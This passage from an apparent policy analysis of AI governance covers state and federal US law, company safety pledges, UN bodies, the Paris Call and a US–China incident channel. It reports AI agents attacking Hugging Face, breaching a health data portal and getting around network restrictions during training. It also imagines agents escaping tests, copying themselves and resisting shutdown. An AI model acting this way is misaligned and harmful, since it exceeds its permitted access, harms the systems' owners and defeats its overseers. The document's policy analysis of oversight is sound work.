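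Colorado moved in the opposite direction. In 2024 it passed a broad law on high-risk AI. Elon Musk's AI company xAI and the US Justice Department both challenged the law in court. The state replaced it in May 2026, before it had taken effect or any court had ruled. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, objected that the new law dropped "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

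Congress may limit what states can do next. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would have stopped states from adding new duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, one of the bill's sponsors proposed making the federal rules a minimum instead, so that stricter state laws would survive. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that a Utah legislator criticised a three-year bar on state rules at a panel on 1 December, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI". A treaty on testing standards could also set only a minimum, which would let a cautious country tighten its rules without waiting for the others.

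### Companies that loosened and tightened their own rules

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company promises to have in place as its models become more capable. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The old pledge had put Anthropic under a disadvantage that its rivals could avoid, and no outside body could enforce it.

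OpenAI became stricter after its agents attacked Hugging Face. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of its training and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). On 20 September an agent got around network restrictions during another training run. Within days OpenAI said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters then reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), that the company had also dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October.

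No treaty procedure could match that speed, because OpenAI needed nobody else's consent to stop training or to resume it. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume once it was confident in its additional safeguards, which left OpenAI to judge its own work. An AI agreement could require a developer to stop training immediately after a serious incident, but let outside inspectors decide whether it could restart.

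### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unauthorised hacking. An internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator would each check that the controls work, and a board committee would oversee the process.

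The accord creates no legal duties. It also does not name a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so two companies could pass audits of very different quality. The companies being audited agreed to meet regularly to develop shared audit standards themselves, and the text mentions that the measures could later become law, as Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* notes.

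The accord is public, but a separate federal framework for reviewing frontier models, which supports a June executive order, was still confidential in September. Advocacy groups asked for its release that month in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). Outsiders cannot tell if officials weaken a confidential framework. Parts of an AI treaty would have to be secret to protect military and commercial information, but the signatories could still publish the limits and every change to them.

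### What a treaty among rivals would lack

Governments and companies loosened these rules when the burden of complying became hard to ignore, as with the Omnibus, Colorado's law and Anthropic's pledge. They tightened the rules after visible harm, such as fake sexual images or the attack on Hugging Face. These are a few prominent cases, so the pattern may not be general. But it is worrying for a treaty meant to prevent a catastrophe, because the burden of a training cap would be obvious from the first day and nobody would see the harm it prevented.

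The EU and the American states have ways to correct a bad revision that a treaty between the United States and China would lack. A member government that loses a vote on an EU law must still obey it, and courts can enforce the result. Neither the United States nor China would let the other outvote it on AI, and no court could make either comply. In the EU and the American states, voters can also replace the people who made the decision. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November 2026, and that more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice.

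A treaty could, however, reduce the competitive pressure behind Anthropic's change of policy. If every leading developer had to stop under the same conditions, a company could pause without giving the lead to a rival. This depends on verification, since a developer that doubted its foreign competitors had stopped would have the same reason as before to continue.

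## International arrangements on AI so far

No international arrangement yet requires the leading AI developers to stop development under the same conditions. Since 2023 governments have mostly signed declarations, and the first treaty on AI, from the Council of Europe, does not limit how capable a system may become. Governments have also set up testing institutes and a scientific panel, and the United States and China have agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. A stronger agreement could build on all of these, depending on their powers.

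### Summits and a network of testing institutes

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Governments also commissioned an international scientific report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, governments issued a ministerial statement that was more specific about the danger, but this time China did not sign. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* lists the 27 countries that signed with the EU. They agreed that AI could pose severe risks if it helped terrorists or other private groups to make chemical or biological weapons.

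Later summits gave more attention to investment and access to AI. The United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement in Paris in February 2025, although China signed it. India hosted a summit in February 2026, and Switzerland will host another in June 2027. Each host chooses its own subjects and drafts a new text, so governments rarely have to account for what they promised last time. This has made the summits easy to attend, but they have not produced a body of rules that later summits could revise.

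The network of government AI safety institutes, which began at Seoul, has probably done more practical work. The UK government said at the launch that members would share information about models and monitor safety incidents. The founding members were the EU and nine countries, including the United States but not China. In a first joint exercise in 2024, institutes tested the same Meta model to see how differences in their methods affected the results. This resembles the early work that Belfield proposed for an international agency. But the network cannot demand access to a model, and governments are free to ignore its findings.

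### A treaty that is easier to leave than to amend

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in September 2024, and the EU, Britain and the United States were among the first to sign. China did not take part in the negotiations. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from Council of Europe members, and binds only those that ratify it.

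Parties to the convention must ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention leaves out national defence, lets states exempt activities that protect national security, and mostly excludes research on systems not yet in use. It would therefore have little effect on a frontier training run by a company or a defence ministry. The research exemption does not cover testing that could interfere with human rights, so an AI agent that escaped from a test might cause the same kind of legal dispute as under the EU AI Act.

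A Conference of the Parties discusses how to interpret the convention and can recommend changes to it. Each party must report to the conference within two years of joining and regularly after that, but the convention has no international inspectors. An amendment needs the approval of the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers, on which the United States has no seat. Every party must then accept it, whereas even the old shipping rule required acceptance by only two-thirds.

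A party can leave the convention on three months' notice, but an amendment needs every other party's acceptance, so a party that wanted a change could find it much quicker to withdraw. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had the same imbalance. The risk is smaller here because the convention's duties are loose and few governments would gain much by leaving, but the imbalance would be a serious flaw in a treaty that capped AI training.

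### The UN panel and Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts serve for three years in a personal capacity, and the panel is not allowed to study military uses of AI. Its first thematic brief, published on 21 September 2026, covers AI safety and the risks from losing human control, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres encouraged experts from frontier companies and safety institutes to engage with the panel. These experts have access to evidence about models that most academic researchers lack.

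The choice of subject matters because governments disagree about whether loss of control is a realistic danger. A shared scientific account could narrow that disagreement, as the ozone assessments did for CFCs. But the ozone experts report to a meeting that can vote to tighten limits. The Dialogue that receives the UN panel's work cannot adopt binding rules, and no one would have to make a decision even if a brief contained alarming new evidence.

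The first Dialogue took place in July 2026. According to UA.News' *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules*, 111 of the countries there had never taken part in AI governance discussions. The second will be in New York in May 2027. UN members are due to review the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement behind both bodies, during the General Assembly session that starts in September 2027. They could use that review to give the panel a formal role, for example by requiring governments to respond in writing when it warns of a new danger.

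### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

On 21 September 2026, the day of the panel's brief, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a joint appeal. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) contains three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
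2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should build on existing bodies and explore creating an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

The institution could convene states, which would be new, but it could not order anyone to stop. For example, if governments had agreed on a threshold of being able to break into well-defended power networks without human help, and testers found a model that could do this, the institution could call a meeting within days. Whether the developer had to pause would depend on what the governments at the meeting decided and whether the developer's own government took part. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight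 of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the Call does not set technical thresholds or create a UN agency.

Reports differ on which countries signed first. The Finnish presidency's text has 22 signatures, from the president of the European Commission and the leaders of 20 countries, including both Finland's president and its prime minister. France is not on that list, and neither are the United States, China or Britain. By November, 32 states and the Commission had signed, according to HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

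Most of the first signatories have no frontier developer to restrain, so they gave up little by signing. Some still have leverage. The Netherlands, for example, is home to the chip-equipment maker ASML, and the EU controls access to a large market. But using that leverage is not part of the Call.

Its founders have also left the institution's form open. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale*, which draws on Politico, reports that Stubb would personally prefer a UN body like the nuclear agency, but did not want countries to reject the idea because of the UN connection. Støre hoped that the G7 and G20 would take it up, since smaller groups are more focused. China is not in the G7, so the G20 looks like the better of his two options for an institution that needs both leading powers.

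### Follow-up in Paris and Bridgetown

French President Emmanuel Macron gathered governments and AI companies on 9 November for a further declaration, the Paris Call. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), the signatories want a common framework for evaluating models that builds on the institute network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They would publish non-sensitive results in a shared public collection. Governments plan confidential channels for whistleblowers, and developers promise to help independent experts evaluate their models and to include ways to shut them down.

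OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Paris Call, but the French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked means of enforcement (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or penalties. Macron later argued that companies should have to accept the Paris principles before they could sell in a market, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. That would give companies an incentive to accept the principles, like the one in Trager and colleagues' certification plan. Governments would first have to turn the principles into requirements that an auditor could check.

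Two weeks after Paris, the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that Guterres asked governments there for a multilateral framework within a year, with independent oversight. The framework would coordinate tests, standards and transparency, but it would not be a treaty. In *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, told Goldberg that countries would keep different national rules while using common terms, comparable evaluations and shared lessons from incidents. If Gill is right, the framework would address one practical weakness of the present patchwork, which is that an institute in one country may not be able to use another's test results.

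Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* found no evidence that the United States or China had promised to support the framework. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to decide how hard to push for it. Guterres has proposed a fund of about $3 billion to help poorer countries test and use AI, but the summit's final declaration names no donors. Poorer countries want the money because they have few people to handle computer emergencies. According to Gill, high-income countries have about 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six. A duty to report AI incidents would have little effect in a country with nobody to detect them.

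### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. The American side raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese side objected to American technology restrictions. In Lima that November, President Biden and President Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment was narrow, and neither side gave up any weapon or accepted any check, but both governments described the same commitment in their accounts of the meeting.

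The next agreement came when Xi visited President Trump in September 2026. In a fact sheet, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, which would next meet by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (summarised in Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The fact sheet did not make clear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

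"Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. China's statement called the talks the China-US AI Dialogue, according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The difference in terms is harmless while the two sides are only talking, but it could matter a great deal in a binding agreement, because many researchers, including Scher and colleagues, reserve "superintelligence" for systems far beyond today's.

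Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi urged Trump to cooperate with China against AI's security risks and to make sure that AI "remains under human control", according to Xinhua, as cited by Rediff (2026). The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decisions AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

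Xinhua's wording does not mention military decisions, and it presents human control as Xi's proposal rather than a joint commitment. Bessent's version is also ambiguous, because a rule about "any" military decision would cover a drone that chose its own target, while a rule about "major" actions might not. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. Until the two governments publish the same wording, the Lima commitment remains clearer, although the Shenzhen understanding may cover more.

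| Arrangement | Who takes part | Legal force | Technical body | Next meeting or review | Who can change it | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Governments that attend | None | Authors of the scientific report | June 2027 | Each host and the states that sign | None |
| Institute network | Nine countries and the EU at its founding | None | The institutes | No fixed review | Its members | Joint tests, with developers' consent |
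| Council of Europe convention | States that ratify, and the EU if it does | Binding | None | Each party's report, due within two years of joining | Committee of Ministers, then every party | Parties' own reports |
| UN panel | 40 experts | Advisory | The panel | Annual report | General Assembly | None |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members | None | The UN panel | May 2027 | General Assembly | None |
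| Call for Control | 32 states and the European Commission | None | None | None set | Its signatories | None, but it asks for an institution to enable it |
| Paris Call | 18 national leaders and 11 AI leaders | None | Draws on the institute network | None set | Its signatories | Independent evaluation, by promise |
| US–China dialogue and channel | United States and China | Political agreement | None announced | Dialogue due by November 2026 | Both governments | None |

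The people who can test models and the governments that would have to act on the results mostly belong to different arrangements. China is outside the institute network, which has the testers, and the incident channel that includes both leading powers has none. The simplest way to connect the two might be for Chinese experts to join a few of the network's exercises, starting with a model that anyone can download, so that no company would have to share its secrets.

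### A fixed red line or a changing scale

Governments that wanted to go further would have to choose what kind of rule to write. The campaign group Red Lines asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on clear and verifiable limits that no developer may cross. Liu Chong, a researcher at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state think tank in Beijing, argues that a changing scale of risk and response would be better than a fixed red line.

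On such a scale, more dangerous abilities might trigger stronger responses. At the lowest level, a government would tell the other side that a model had shown a new ability to attack computer networks. If the model could carry out a whole attack without human help, both governments would test it. If it could also copy itself to other machines and resist shutdown, the developer would stop training until both sides were satisfied. As methods improved, experts could revise the tests for each level without renegotiating the agreement.

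A scale of danger levels suits a technology that changes quickly, and it lets governments act before the danger is extreme. Its weakness is that a government could insist that its model belonged one level down, especially when the next level would require a pause. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, cooperation collapsed when the danger point was uncertain, so a scale would need precise tests for each level. At least the top level could reasonably be a red line.

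Some company leaders have also asked for measures more flexible than a ban. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk endorsed the essay, ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Altman had already asked the G7 in June for an international forum to set testing standards, according to KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026).

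Amodei and Liu both want restraint to depend on evidence. Amodei's pacing concerns how fast companies develop AI, and companies could begin it without a treaty. Liu's scale concerns how governments respond to a given risk, so it needs at least two governments that accept the same measurements. The two could be combined if evaluators inside companies supplied the evidence for moving up or down the scale. However, China would have to trust evaluators at American companies, and the United States would want evaluators to have the same access to Chinese companies.

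The industry is also divided. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* reports that the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead at full speed. A slowdown would leave Nvidia with unsold chips, while companies already at the frontier might gain from one that also bound their competitors. These motives do not show that anyone is wrong about the danger, but they are reasons for governments to measure it themselves.

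### What the incident channel would need in order to grow

The channel between Washington and Beijing is the only arrangement designed for the two leading powers to tell each other about a specific AI failure. The two governments first need to define an incident, and analysts who spoke to VOA suggested different definitions. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

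The July attack on Hugging Face would count under Triolo's definition, but perhaps not under Chan's, because it did no physical damage. Triolo's definition would exclude an OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian health data portal, which VOA also mentions, because the portal was in neither the United States nor China. Yet China would learn as much about what American agents can do from that breach as from one in California. The two governments could start by using Chan's threshold for urgent calls and collecting less serious cases in a regular report.

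Next, major AI companies would have to report serious incidents to their own governments, and Triolo thinks both countries would need domestic rules requiring this. The White House accord of September is voluntary, and the state laws in California and New York require companies to report to state officials. Companies can also be slow to learn that their own systems were involved. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack took place on 11–13 July, but OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents had likely carried it out. For more than a week, the US government could have told China that an attack had happened, but not who was behind it.

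A useful rule would therefore require two messages. The first might go out within 24 hours of detection and cover only what had happened, whether it was continuing, and whom to contact. A fuller report could follow after a month, when the company had worked out the cause. Governments would be more willing to send the first message if both had agreed that it was not an admission of fault.

The channel also needs people who can understand the messages. Triolo expects it to need dedicated technical staff, who could work in existing safety institutes or new regulatory bodies. If a Chinese cloud provider saw thousands of AI agents probing its servers, those staff would have to judge quickly whether the cause was an escaped test, a criminal attack or an operation by the other government. Melanie Sisson of Brookings separates research accidents from deliberate attacks for a similar reason, and thinks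 both leaders should be told quickly about an incident that touched nuclear command systems. The staff could practise with invented incidents several times a year.

Finally, the channel needs a date on which the two sides must review it. A good precedent is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 after years of dangerous manoeuvres between their warships. It renewed automatically every three years, and the two sides had to meet every year to discuss how it was working. Within a year of signing, they added a protocol to protect merchant ships.

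An AI channel could grow in a similar way. At the first annual review, the two sides could compare every notice with what each had learned from other sources, and change the definition if it had missed something important. They could then add advance notice of risky cyber tests, and later of large training runs, an early stage in the path Scher and colleagues outline. Each addition would give both sides more experience checking each other's statements before they had to rely on those statements for a limit.

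### Doubts about going further

Few analysts expect the channel to lead to an arms control treaty soon. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the two countries can agree on. He argues that the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so a limit would require the United States to give up its lead and China to give up its chance of catching up. Sisson did not expect major breakthroughs in November either, although she thought even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation.

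American policy supports McGuire's view. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said that the American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Both governments can hold that view and still want to know about an escaped agent, but each will find it hard to tell the other how the agent escaped. Triolo thinks that how long the channel lasts will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

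The agreement on incidents at sea also gives reason for modest expectations. It outlasted the Soviet Union, but it regulated how warships operated and never limited how many either side could build. The record between the United States and China is worse. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart. If China refused to answer the AI channel during a dispute over chips, an American warning about an escaped agent might go unanswered while the agent spread.
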